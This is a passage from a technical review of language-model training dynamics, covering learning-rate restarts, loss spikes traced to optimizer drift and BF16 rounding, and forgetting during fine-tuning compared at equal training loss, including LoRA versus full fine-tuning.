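The formula does not explain the spike that occurred without warmup, because it predicts that the loss responds to a sudden change in learning rate over about a thousand steps, and the spike came within the first few. The optimizer reset is a more likely cause. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues kept the learning rate and the kind of data constant and reset only Adam's averages. The loss jumped and recovered immediately. A restart can therefore disturb the loss in two ways, briefly through the reset and more slowly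 through the higher learning rate.

The formula also assumes that the data stay the same. Tissue and colleagues defend its use for continued pre-training by arguing that restarts change the loss far more than new data does, citing both earlier studies. But in the figures from Ibrahim and colleagues, new data accounted for more of the rise in loss than the restart did, even with two similar English collections.

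### When to measure

Both teams reported that restarted models failed to recover, or to recover quickly, on unchanged data, but they looked while the learning rate was still high. Gupta and colleagues stopped after 50 billion tokens of a schedule that takes 240 billion to reach its minimum, when the rate was about 92% of its peak. Ibrahim and colleagues show the first 100 billion tokens, by which point the rate had fallen to about 78% of its peak. According to the annealing formula, most of the rise should have remained at both points.

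To find a lasting effect, a researcher has to wait until the learning rate has returned to the value it had before the restart. A temporary effect, such as one from an optimizer reset, shows up only in early measurements, in this case during the first few thousand steps.

Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues tests more directly for lasting harm. They trained models on three successive portions of SlimPajama, each of 100 billion tokens. One model's learning rate fell over each portion and restarted at the next, while two others used schedules without restarts. The final losses were similar. On a set of English ability tests, the restarted model averaged 33.7%, against 33.3% and 34.0% for the others. Two restarts on unchanged data had no clear effect on loss or general ability, at least in this small model, which scored poorly on many of the tests.

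*Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports temporary drops in accuracy in a language model that answers search queries by generating the identifier of a web page. The model was trained in rounds, and the learning rate was raised to 0.0001 over 300 steps at the start of each. The share of queries for which it ranked the right page first fell by 4.6 percentage points at the start of the second round and by 3.6 at the start of the third, then recovered. The training examples were not identical from round to round, so part of the fall may be a data effect.

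In the last round, the developers also branched off a second run with a lower learning rate, which they held constant until a decay at the end. It finished 0.34 points below the main run. A test shortly after a restart would therefore have suggested a problem more than ten times as large as the final difference between the two schedules.

### Schedules without a jump

The early studies assumed the model's learning rate had already decayed. Ibrahim and colleagues proposed "infinite schedules" to avoid restarts. The rate warms up once, falls to a moderate level and stays there while new data keep arriving. To release a model, the developer trains a copy while quickly lowering the rate. Further training resumes from the version saved before that final decay.

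Many recent projects use a similar schedule called warmup-stable-decay, which holds the rate at its peak until the final decay. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) reports that it matched or beat a cosine schedule at the chosen peak rate and at every lower one tested. The developers could start the decay from any checkpoint saved during the constant phase, with Adam's averages intact. They chose an earlier checkpoint than the last because search performance tended to get worse late in that phase. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a variant in which the rate falls slowly during an open-ended first phase, so developers can change the data before a long final decay.

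These schedules remove the jump, but the data and the learning rate can still change together. For some models, the Shopify team stopped mixing in general text when the decay began, so comparing test results before and after the decay can't separate the effect of the lower rate from that of the new mixture. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a simpler schedule that keeps the learning rate constant after warmup, even when training moves on to higher-quality data. A shift in behaviour when the data changes could not then come from a change in the learning rate.

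Most open models have already been through their final learning-rate decay, so people who build on someone else's model often have to start from a decayed one. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers also release a version with less decay, because such versions reached a lower loss on new data in their experiments. Gupta and colleagues had found no benefit from starting with earlier versions of Pythia, but those versions had also been trained on less text.

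Testing several peak learning rates before the main experiment takes little compute and can limit the damage from a restart. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) tried three peak rates for continued training of a Qwen model, each for 250 steps on ordinary text. It used the highest rate that kept the held-out loss within 0.01 of the original model's, which was 0.00004. But 250 steps may be too few to show the whole rise if the loss takes a thousand steps to respond.

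Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, averaged a model's weights from before and after continued pre-training, and the model recovered most of the general ability it had lost. Training for a long time at a high learning rate, then favouring the old weights in the average, worked better than training cautiously. Averaging makes attribution harder because it reduces both the changes caused by the data and those caused by the learning rate.

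### Refusals and values

Nobody appears to have measured refusals or values before and after a restart on unchanged data. The 2023 and 2024 experiments could not have done so, because their models had no safety training and so no refusals to lose. A rise in loss also cannot be converted into a rate of harmful answers, because the loss averages over every token of ordinary text, while a refusal often depends on the first few words of an answer.

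In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) measured refusals after continued pre-training, but they varied the data and kept the recipe fixed. They trained copies of a model with about one billion weights on a final 500 million tokens of different kinds of text, then gave every copy the same instruction training. After this, the copy trained on text about safety refused harmful requests no more often than the one trained on web text. Both then went through the same preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points for the web-text copy and by 24.0 for the safety-text copy.

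A restart could likewise leave a difference that appears only after more training. Researchers could test for this with the same design by giving every copy the same final text, drawn from the original pre-training mixture, and varying only the learning-rate schedule. They would lower the rate to the same final value in each copy and measure refusals after both instruction training and preference training.

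For a finished chat model, unchanged data would mean the instruction and safety examples from its last training stage. Developers often keep these private, so the control is easiest to run on fully open models. If refusals fell after a restart on those examples, new data could not be the cause.

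## Loss spikes: whether the batch or the state of the run is to blame

Training loss sometimes jumps mid-run even though nobody has changed the dataset or the settings. Such a loss spike may last a few steps or ruin the run. Engineers often treat it as a data problem, so they go back to a saved checkpoint, skip the batches around the spike and resume training. That should work if a bad batch caused the spike. If the weights or Adam's running averages had already become unstable, a different batch will soon cause another spike.

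*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on models with 28 million to 1.4 billion weights. It studied fast spikes, from which the loss recovers, and what it calls time-bomb spikes, which come late in long runs and from which the loss never recovers. To make such small models spike, the researchers used peak learning rates of around 0.1, about 700 times the rate for the largest *K2-Horizon* model. They warn that their findings may not fully carry over to larger models trained normally.

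### Removing the tokens or the batch

During a fast spike, a small number of tokens had losses above 100. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. The researchers flagged tokens whose loss was extreme compared with the previous 256 steps and masked them out of training. Masking as little as 0.2% of tokens removed the major spikes. In a batch of 262,144 tokens, that is about 520 tokens, which at a loss of 100 each would add 0.2 to the batch average. But the masked run learned less well overall, and part of the improvement may come from how the loss was calculated, since leaving out the highest values makes the average smoother.

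At the peak of one spike, the model was completing the word "Commandery" in a passage of held-out text. It gave nearly all the probability to "Commandible", which produced a loss of 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss on the same target fell to 12.7. Held-out text never updates the weights, so this passage did not cause the spike. The model itself was already malfunctioning, although a training batch could have caused the malfunction a step or two earlier.

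Chen and colleagues then skipped every whole batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level, and restored the optimizer state from one or two steps before. New spikes soon followed. They concluded that the instability lay in the weights and optimizer state, and that filtering the data treats only a symptom. But Adam's averages from two steps earlier reflect almost the same gradients, so the experiment doesn't show whether a longer rollback would have helped.

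### The same batches in different models

The models in these experiments used normalization layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. Many current models also multiply each normalized activation by a learned number, called a gain. Chen and colleagues trained five pairs of models, one with gains and one without, using the same seed and otherwise identical settings within each pair. All five models without gains had fast spikes, and all five with gains trained smoothly. The batches that accompanied a spike in one model caused none in its pair, so the batches alone could not have caused the spikes. Gains are part of the model, so this result doesn't show that the optimizer caused them either.

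*K2-Horizon* contains an unplanned comparison of the same kind at a much larger scale. Its models with 3.7 and 36 billion weights saw the same batches at every step, with the same learning rate and warmup. Over 1.1 million steps, the smaller model had 226 spikes and the larger one had 33. The paper defines a spike relative to each run's usual fluctuations, so the counts are not perfectly comparable, but shared batches can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. Anyone could use the released training logs to check whether the two models often spiked at the same steps. If they did, the data probably contributed.

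### How Adam makes the output scores drift

Adding gains did not prevent time-bomb spikes. In one example, two models with 404 million weights trained almost identically through most of 96 billion tokens, and then the one with the higher learning rate got steadily worse. Chen and colleagues trace this failure to the output layer, where Adam slowly shifts the scores the model converts into probabilities.

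The output layer has a row of weights e_i for each token i in the vocabulary. Multiplying that row by the model's final activations h gives the token's score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

```
z_i = e_i · h
p_i = exp(z_i) / sum over j of exp(z_j)
```

The gradient of the loss with respect to row i is (p_i − y_i)h, where y_i is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The probabilities p_i sum to 1 and so do the y_i, so the gradients of all the rows sum to zero. Gradient descent therefore raises some rows and lowers others without moving their average. Momentum preserves this balance because it is a running average of past gradients, which sum to zero across the rows at every step.

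Adam breaks the balance by dividing each entry by the square root of its own v. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, h is a single number equal to 1, and the gradients for the three rows are −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Gradient descent changes the rows by 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2 times the learning rate, so their average doesn't change. Adam's first step has the same size for every weight, so it changes the rows by 1, −1 and −1 times the learning rate, and their average falls by a third of the learning rate. Later steps are usually less extreme, but v differs greatly between common and rare tokens, so the changes still may not cancel. Over a long run, the average row drifts, which makes the average logit drift too.

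In exact arithmetic, this drift is harmless. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(c), so the factor cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so do the gradients that the output layer passes back to the rest of the model.

### How rounding makes the drift harmful

Most large training runs do much of their arithmetic in BF16, which keeps only about eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart between 1 and 2, but 8 apart between 1,024 and 2,048. Chen and colleagues give the example of two logits, 0 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both drift down by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024, and BF16 rounds both to −1,024. Later calculations cannot recover the difference, so the probabilities become 50% each. If the second token is the correct one, its loss rises from 0.31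 to 0.69.

To test this explanation, the researchers varied only the output layer's numerical precision in models with 28 million weights, each trained on 16 billion tokens. The most precise setting used 32-bit numbers throughout the layer. Mixed precision, the usual choice, stores the weights in 32 bits but rounds them to BF16 for calculation. The least precise setting also stored the layer's weights and optimizer state in BF16. The table shows how many of the five seeds ended in a time-bomb spike. A dash means no reported result.

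| Output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Mixed precision | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| BF16 storage | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The logits also grew in the 32-bit runs, but those runs stayed stable, so growth alone was not enough to cause failure. In the other runs, the gap between the BF16 logits and a 32-bit recalculation grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. Comparing the first two rows is the cleaner test, because BF16 storage also rounds the updates to the weights and Adam's averages.

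The researchers also targeted the drift itself by training the output layer with SGD with momentum and the rest of the model with AdamW. This prevented time-bomb spikes in all five seeds at a learning rate of 0.1 in mixed precision. But switching to SGD also changes the step sizes for most tokens, so it might have worked for another reason.

A remedy called μ-centering provides a sharper test. It keeps AdamW and subtracts the average row from every row after each update. In exact arithmetic with no weight decay, this should not change the predictions or gradients. Yet it prevented the failures in all five seeds, which is strong evidence that rounding matters.

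The researchers also tuned AdamW's settings for the output layer in the 404-million-weight models, to check whether replacing AdamW had worked better only because they tuned its replacement more carefully. Raising b1 from 0.9 to 0.99 closed much of the gap in final loss, but every AdamW variant still failed at the highest learning rate. With SGD with momentum, training stayed stable when the output layer stored its numbers in BF16, but it ended at a noticeably higher loss than with the other remedies.

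Rounding can affect the gradient of the loss as well as the logits. Once the model is very confident, standard software can round the correct token's gradient to zero. Chen and colleagues tested a calculation that avoids this error. In mixed precision, none of the five runs failed within 16 billion tokens, even though the logits and their rounding error kept growing. With BF16 storage, all five still failed, but later. Both kinds of rounding error therefore seem to contribute, and coarse logits alone may take longer to make a run fail.

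These late failures were optimizer artifacts, since the same data trained stably with a 32-bit output layer. A fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps has little time to develop such a drift, but it may start with one from pre-training.

### Forty restarts from one checkpoint

The loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555 of its first phase. Guessing uniformly among the 250,624 tokens in its vocabulary would have given a loss of 12.4. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500 and failed again at nearly the same place. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within a few steps. Training got past this point after a rollback to step 196,000, but the problem returned near step 200,520. Engineers restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times, and it continued past the problem only after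 they went back to step 200,000.

The state of the run mattered in either case, but a particular batch could have contributed to the spike only if each restart brought back the same batches in the same order. The developers call the restarts replays, but their account doesn't state the order. If the order was the same, the batches around step 199,538 later passed harmlessly through a model retrained from step 196,000, so they could not have caused the spike alone. If the order changed, training from the same checkpoint kept failing on different batches, which points even more strongly to the checkpoint.

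Retraining from step 196,000 with the same batches in the same order should have reproduced the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the spike with it. But large clusters of chips don't always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can grow over 3,500 steps. This could also explain why one of the six attempts got past step 199,538.

The weights are more likely to have caused the spike than Adam's stored averages. With the developers' b2 of 0.95, only about 14% of the old v remains 38 steps after a restart, so most of v here came from gradients calculated since the restart. Stale averages can cause spikes in other cases, such as the batch-size changes that Sakip and colleagues described.

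Replaying the same batches from a different checkpoint is more informative, provided their order is known. Google did this with PaLM, a large language model, and Chen and colleagues note that the spikes did not return.

Because of rollbacks, anyone who studies only the finished model also misses much of this history. The first phase of the largest K2-Horizon run had 267 spikes, 184 of them on branches the developers later abandoned.

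### When a spike needs both

*Every FLOP Counts* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes training the Ling models, the larger of which has 290 billion weights. They write that "specific data and optimizer state combinations" often cause loss spikes. On this view, such a spike requires both a particular batch and a particular optimizer state.

Suppose a spike occurs only when a triggering batch meets a susceptible state. If a spike counts as 1 and no spike as 0, the interaction between batch and state is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Changing either one removes the spike, so a researcher who changes only the batch will blame the data, and one who changes only the state will blame the optimizer or the weights.

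Acting on their explanation, the Ling developers skipped the update when a wide spike first occurred, saved the data and retried the step. If the spike returned, they lowered the learning rate for that step. Together with other stabilising measures, this left a run with no wide spikes, whereas skipping batches in the experiments by Chen and colleagues delayed spikes by only a few steps. The learning rates may explain the difference. At rates near 0.1, a susceptible model may encounter a triggering batch almost immediately, while in an ordinary run such batches may be rare enough to avoid. Neither team tested this, and the Ling developers give no figures from a comparison run without their measures.

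The timing of spikes also suggests that the learning rate affects how prone a run is to them. In *K2-Horizon*, the one model whose learning rate decayed during pre-training had 91% of its spikes in the first 40% of the run. The runs that held a constant rate had between 43% and 67% of theirs in that period. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier 70-billion-weight model from the same institute, also trained with a decaying rate, and reports that the vast majority of its spikes came early. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

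Faulty hardware may also be to blame. The Ling developers report that malfunctioning chips or slow machines can cause spikes, so a restart on different machines may succeed for reasons unrelated to the batch or the checkpoint.

### What a spike leaves behind

Narrow spikes appear to do little lasting damage to the loss. In *BioMatrix*, Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) continued training two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 304.4 billion tokens of text and data about molecules and proteins. The loss spiked several times and recovered within a few steps without intervention. They found essentially comparable held-out losses in checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike, but don't give the figures. They suspect that occasional batches with large gradients caused the spikes, but did not test this by replaying those batches.

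This comparison could miss a small amount of harm because the later checkpoint has also had more training, which would normally lower its loss. If the spike raised the loss as much as the extra steps lowered it, the two checkpoints would look equal. A run that covered the same steps without spiking would show how much the model should have improved.

Wide loss spikes are more worrying than narrow ones. The *K2-V2* developers let training continue through narrow spikes but roll the run back after wide ones, because they have seen wide spikes sometimes hurt performance on later tests. *Every FLOP Counts* draws the same distinction, but neither source gives figures.

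The timing of a spike can also matter. In a 2024 experiment, researchers pre-trained a model with 0.1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and started the final learning-rate decay at different points. When the decay began right after a spike, before the loss had recovered, the final validation loss was about 0.02 higher, which is about 2% higher perplexity. That run's decay was also shorter, 6% of training instead of 8%, so the spike may not explain the whole difference. The researchers advise waiting until the loss settles or starting the decay from a checkpoint before the spike. Fine-tuning runs often lower the learning rate from early on, so a spike near the end could leave little chance to recover.

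All these findings come from pre-training or continued pre-training, and the researchers judged the damage by loss or general ability, without comparing refusals or values before and after a spike. A model's abilities can also change sharply without a loss spike, and its refusals might too. In the 3.7-billion-weight *K2-Horizon* model, scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points at one checkpoint and recovered by the next, with no spike in the training loss.

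### Measuring and replaying a spike

To find out whether a spike changes safety behaviour, a researcher should save the weights, the optimizer state and the exact order of batches throughout the run. The researcher can first compare the attack success rate just before the spike, at its peak and after the loss recovers. Because ordinary training may also change refusals, the researcher also needs a second run from the same earlier checkpoint that goes through those steps without a spike. Slight differences in the arithmetic may be enough to avoid the spike, as they may have been for K2-Horizon. Otherwise, the researcher could calculate the output layer in 32 bits or briefly lower the learning rate, but either would also change the training recipe.

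Replaying the run then helps to locate the cause:

| Replay | If the spike returns | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, same batches | The spike is reproducible | Chance or hardware contributed |
| Different checkpoint, same batches | These batches can trigger spikes in more than one state | The original state mattered |
| Same checkpoint, different batches | The state is susceptible to more than one set of batches | The original batches mattered |

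Each replay needs several attempts, since even the same K2-Horizon checkpoint did not fail every time. The different checkpoint should come from well before the spike or from a run with another seed, because the state one or two steps earlier is nearly identical. If the spike disappears in both the second and the third replay, it probably required the combination of that batch and that state. In a fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps, these replays take little compute.

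Skipping batches or masking tokens is a poor control when the question is how a dataset changes behaviour, because it changes the dataset as well as stopping the spike. Suppose a model that reliably refuses harmful requests is trained on answers that comply with them. It will give the first words of those answers very low probabilities, so a rule that masks high-loss tokens may remove the words that would teach it to comply. The model might then keep refusing in the masked run because it never learned from those words, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the spike made it stop refusing in the original run.

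## Forgetting compared at equal training loss

A higher learning rate usually makes a fine-tuned model forget more, but it also makes the model learn faster. After 500 steps, the model trained at the higher rate may do worse on general questions only because it has learned more from the new data. In that case, a lower rate just delays the forgetting, and training for longer at that rate would produce much the same model.

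A loss-matched comparison tests this objection. The researcher trains the same starting model at several learning rates and compares checkpoints with the same training loss, regardless of how many steps each one took. If the amount of learning explains the forgetting, a plot of forgetting against training loss should show the same curve for every run. Separate curves would mean that the learning rate also affects forgetting in some other way.

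Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, ran this comparison on versions of OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3 with about one billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH, conversations in which people chose the better of two replies. The learning rate stayed constant after 20 steps of warmup. With a decaying schedule, two runs that reached the same loss at different steps would also have been at different points in the decay. Each run ended when the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving, or after 30,000 steps.

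They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Every run lost accuracy. At the same training loss, the runs with higher learning rates had lost more, so the amount of learning could not be the whole explanation. (Rofin and colleagues tested the original models without chat formatting and the fine-tuned ones with it. This may inflate the total loss of accuracy, but it affects every learning rate alike.)

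The pattern was less clear on a second dataset, Tülu 3, a broad mixture of instructions. Accuracy fell early in training, then barely changed while the training loss kept falling. This also counts against the objection, because the later learning caused little further forgetting.

### How far the representations turn

Rofin and colleagues also checked whether models with the same training loss differed internally. For each token, a layer passes on a long list of numbers, its activations. The activations for many tokens form a cloud of points, and a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the k perpendicular directions along which the cloud varies most. Together these directions span a subspace. The mean principal angle (MPA) measures how far the fine-tuned model's subspace has turned away from the original's:

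```
M = Q_base * transpose(Q_tuned)
angle_i = arccos(s_i)
MPA = (angle_1 + ... + angle_k) / k
```

Each Q holds the k directions of one model as rows, and s_i is the i-th singular value of M. Suppose k is 2 and the two subspaces are planes in three-dimensional space, tilted 30 degrees to each other. They share the line where they cross, so the two angles are 0 and 30 degrees and the mean is 15 degrees. Identical subspaces have a mean of 0, and the maximum is 90 degrees.

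The measure misses some changes. If fine-tuning doubled every activation, for example, the angle would stay at zero. As a check, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to break Gemma 3's activations into separate features. The change in those features correlated almost perfectly with the angle.

At any given training loss, models trained at higher learning rates had moved further from the original model. Most of this difference arose in the first steps of training.

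### Why larger steps cause more forgetting

To explain the difference, Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 updates of OLMo 1. For each update, they calculated the loss and the principal angle at several points between the old and new weights. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the update, while the loss fell more and more slowly.

Suppose a step of size 1 turns the representations by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 3, while a step of size 2 turns them by 2 units and lowers the loss by only 4. Lowering the loss by 12 then takes either four small steps, which turn the representations by 4 units, or three large steps, which turn them by 6. This assumes that successive turns add up instead of cancelling, and the angles measured over whole runs suggest that they do, at least partly.

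The same pattern appeared in a very small model trained with plain gradient descent on small batches, so the effect doesn't depend on Adam. The model started with some features that the new task needed and others that it didn't. Every run reached almost zero training loss, but runs with larger steps erased more of the unneeded features.

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, give another reason to expect most damage early on. They prove that, for small steps of plain gradient descent, the forgetting in one step is at most roughly

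constant × learning rate × √(loss on the current batch)

At a constant learning rate, this limit is highest at the start, when the model predicts the new data worst. They therefore made the learning rate inversely proportional to the square root of the recent loss, so that it is half as high at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 1. An upper limit doesn't show how much forgetting actually occurs, and the proof doesn't cover AdamW, which they used in their experiments. But the schedule worked well when they taught Qwen3-4B facts about fictional authors:

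| Schedule | Accuracy on the new facts | Change on four general tests | Change on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | −9.6 points | −13.9 points |
| Standard, low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points | – |
| Loss-adaptive | 83.3% | +0.1 points | −2.6 points |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives true answers rather than repeating common misconceptions. The model learned the new facts almost equally well in the standard and loss-adaptive runs, which used the same data, so most of the forgetting in the standard run was an optimizer artifact. In the low-rate run, the model forgot little but also learned much less.

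### Sharpness

How much a given step damages a model also depends on the model's sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around its weights. For a single weight w with loss (λ/2)w², the sharpness is λ and the gradient is λw. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. If ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the magnitude of w grows without limit. Training therefore can't settle where the sharpness is above 2/η.

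In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it is close to this limit. When the learning rate decays from 0.0003 to 0.00003, the limit becomes ten times higher, so the model can move into a sharper region. (Adam rescales the gradients and language-model training is noisy, so 2/η is only a rough guide here.)

Rofin and colleagues used this idea to explain catastrophic overtraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) had reported that, at a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, models pre-trained for longer forget more. Rofin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the learning rate decays during pre-training, which leaves the model sharper and easier to damage.

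The researchers estimated sharpness by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Sharpness rose during the pre-training of five models. In the two trained with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, it stayed flat until the learning rate began to decay, then climbed steeply. When the researchers fine-tuned successive checkpoints of SmolLM3 for 500 steps, forgetting rose sharply at the same point in pre-training.

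The timing is suggestive, but developers often change the data mixture when the decay begins, which could have the same effect. A direct test didn't support the explanation. Rofin and colleagues continued pre-training SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decay over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that their different training text interfered.

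Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, where they varied the length of the learning-rate decay themselves. They pre-trained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuned them on code at many learning rates, and compared forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss. The models whose learning rate decayed over only the last 5% of pre-training forgot least, although a 20% decay gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning. This fits the earlier finding that models whose learning rate never decayed did best after fine-tuning.

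For small changes to the weights, Watts and colleagues approximate forgetting as

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (sharpness in that direction)

The formula therefore predicts that forgetting quadruples when the distance doubles and halves when the sharpness halves. In the experiments, it usually overestimated forgetting, especially at high fine-tuning rates, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

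They also reduced sharpness directly with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to keep its loss low even after a small harmful change to its weights. When they used it throughout pre-training, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.1 instead of 0.5, at the same fine-tuning loss. When they used it only for a last stage of 50 billion tokens in the one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2, the model lost 31% less of its general ability after fine-tuning on mathematics, but there was no such benefit after fine-tuning on music.

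Besides decay, limited capacity may help explain why longer pre-training makes models fragile, as Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, after which it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Among models of different sizes that reached the same pre-training loss, the larger ones forgot less.

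### The learning-forgetting frontier

Comparing runs at one training loss shows forgetting at only one level of learning. To compare across levels of learning, a researcher can plot every checkpoint from every learning rate by its loss on the new task, which measures learning, and its loss on ordinary text, which measures forgetting, then keep those that no other checkpoint beats on both. For example, a checkpoint with losses of 1.0 and 3.2 drops out if another has losses of 0.9 and 3.1. The remaining checkpoints form the learning-forgetting frontier, which shows the least forgetting a training method achieved at each level of learning.

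In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) used frontiers to compare optimizers. They pre-trained two small GPT-2 models on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. They then fine-tuned each model with each optimizer on mathematics, code and general instructions, at four or five learning rates.

Each model had a better tradeoff between learning new tasks and forgetting when it was fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pre-train it, whether AdamW or Muon. Neither optimizer was better for fine-tuning both models, so the two stages interact. Fine-tuning using plain gradient descent with momentum also taught the new tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting.

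Liu and colleagues attribute the result to how each optimizer shapes a model's activations. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the layer's output for an input x changes by ΔW·x. They estimate forgetting from the average squared size of this change on pre-training text. An update therefore causes less forgetting if it acts mostly in directions other than those of the inputs the layer usually receives from that text.

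Adam changes every weight by a roughly similar amount. If no weight in a linear layer changes by more than u, no single output can change by more than u times the sum of the absolute values in the input x. For example, an input of 100 numbers has Euclidean length 1 if one number is 1 and the rest are 0, or if every number is 0.1. The sum is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second, so an update with the same u could change an output ten times as much in the second case.

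Models pre-trained with AdamW had much sparser activations (more values close to zero), which keeps this sum small. Muon instead limits how much an update can stretch any input, so its limit depends on the length of x, not its sparsity. Muon therefore suits the denser activations of a model pre-trained with it.

Liu and colleagues turn this argument into a proof, but it assumes that the pre-training optimizer shapes activations in this way, and it holds only up to constant factors. They also don't report variation between seeds, which matters because a frontier keeps the best checkpoints, including any that did well by luck. Zhao and colleagues, whose models were about ten times larger, found an interaction mostly no bigger than seed noise, though they compared benchmark scores instead of frontiers. The advantage of keeping the same optimizer may therefore be small in larger models.

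### Does LoRA forget less?

Many developers use LoRA partly because they expect it to preserve a model's existing abilities. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. They tested each method at a single learning rate, the one that gave the best performance on the new task.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, with four learning rates for full fine-tuning and four for LoRA. When they picked the rate with the best mathematics score for each method, they got the same result as Biderman and colleagues. But at lower rates, full fine-tuning learned more and forgot less than LoRA. On GPT-2, for every LoRA checkpoint, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less.

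The original conclusion was right for the runs compared, but those runs differed in learning rate as well as method. The same problem affected comparisons between LoRA ranks. Rank 256 seemed to forget less than rank 64, mainly because training rank 256 at the highest learning rate failed and the researchers had to use a lower one.

Other studies show how much the difference in forgetting depends on whether the methods have learned the same amount. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several tasks in turn and forgot 19.9% with full fine-tuning but only 0.6% with LoRA. LoRA also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so part of the difference may come from LoRA learning less. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the methods after they had learned about the same amount. Full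 fine-tuning taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer 27.1% of the medical questions it had previously got wrong, and LoRA taught it to answer 27.4%. The model forgot 46.5% of its earlier correct answers with full fine-tuning and 50.4% with LoRA.

The strongest result in LoRA's favour comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning it to classify satellite images. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy on the new task and retained 41.2% of the model's accuracy on a set of everyday images, while LoRA reached 95.2% and retained 86.4%. Lowering the learning rate didn't close the gap. The full fine-tuning run with the lowest rate, out of four, retained only 55.0%. A still lower rate might have done better, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that LoRA's advantage always comes from the learning rate.

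*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five similar methods and finds that LoRA forgot least in nine of twelve settings. But the paper chose each method's learning rate by performance on the new task, the same rule that made the earlier comparison with full fine-tuning misleading. Comparing the methods' full frontiers could change the ranking.

Learning rate also matters in the debate over whether models forget less when they train on their own answers than on answers written by others. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on other people's examples of using software tools. A run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task than the run that did best on that task, but 9.27 points higher on tests of earlier abilities. Some differences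 between the methods remained after careful tuning. On bar exam questions, with forgetting limited to 3 points, ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy by 7.3 points, while a method based on the model's own answers improved it by 18.5.

### What equal loss leaves unequal

Two runs with the same training loss can still differ greatly in how far their weights have moved. Rofin and colleagues describe such runs as having moved equivalent distances "with respect to the SFT objective", but this only means that their losses are equal. Forgetting can still be attributed to the learning rate, since moving the weights further is one way a higher learning rate could cause it. But the comparison alone can't show how the learning rate causes forgetting.

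Joshi and colleagues tracked the size of the weight changes in several ways, along with the training loss, but neither clearly distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the rest. This fits the formula of Watts and colleagues, in which forgetting depends on both how far the weights move and how sharply the loss curves in that direction.

Runs matched on loss also differ in their number of steps. Marek and colleagues found that at low learning rates, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss was roughly inversely proportional to the rate, so training at a tenth of the rate took about ten times as many steps. On a small dataset, the run with the lower rate therefore repeats each example many more times.

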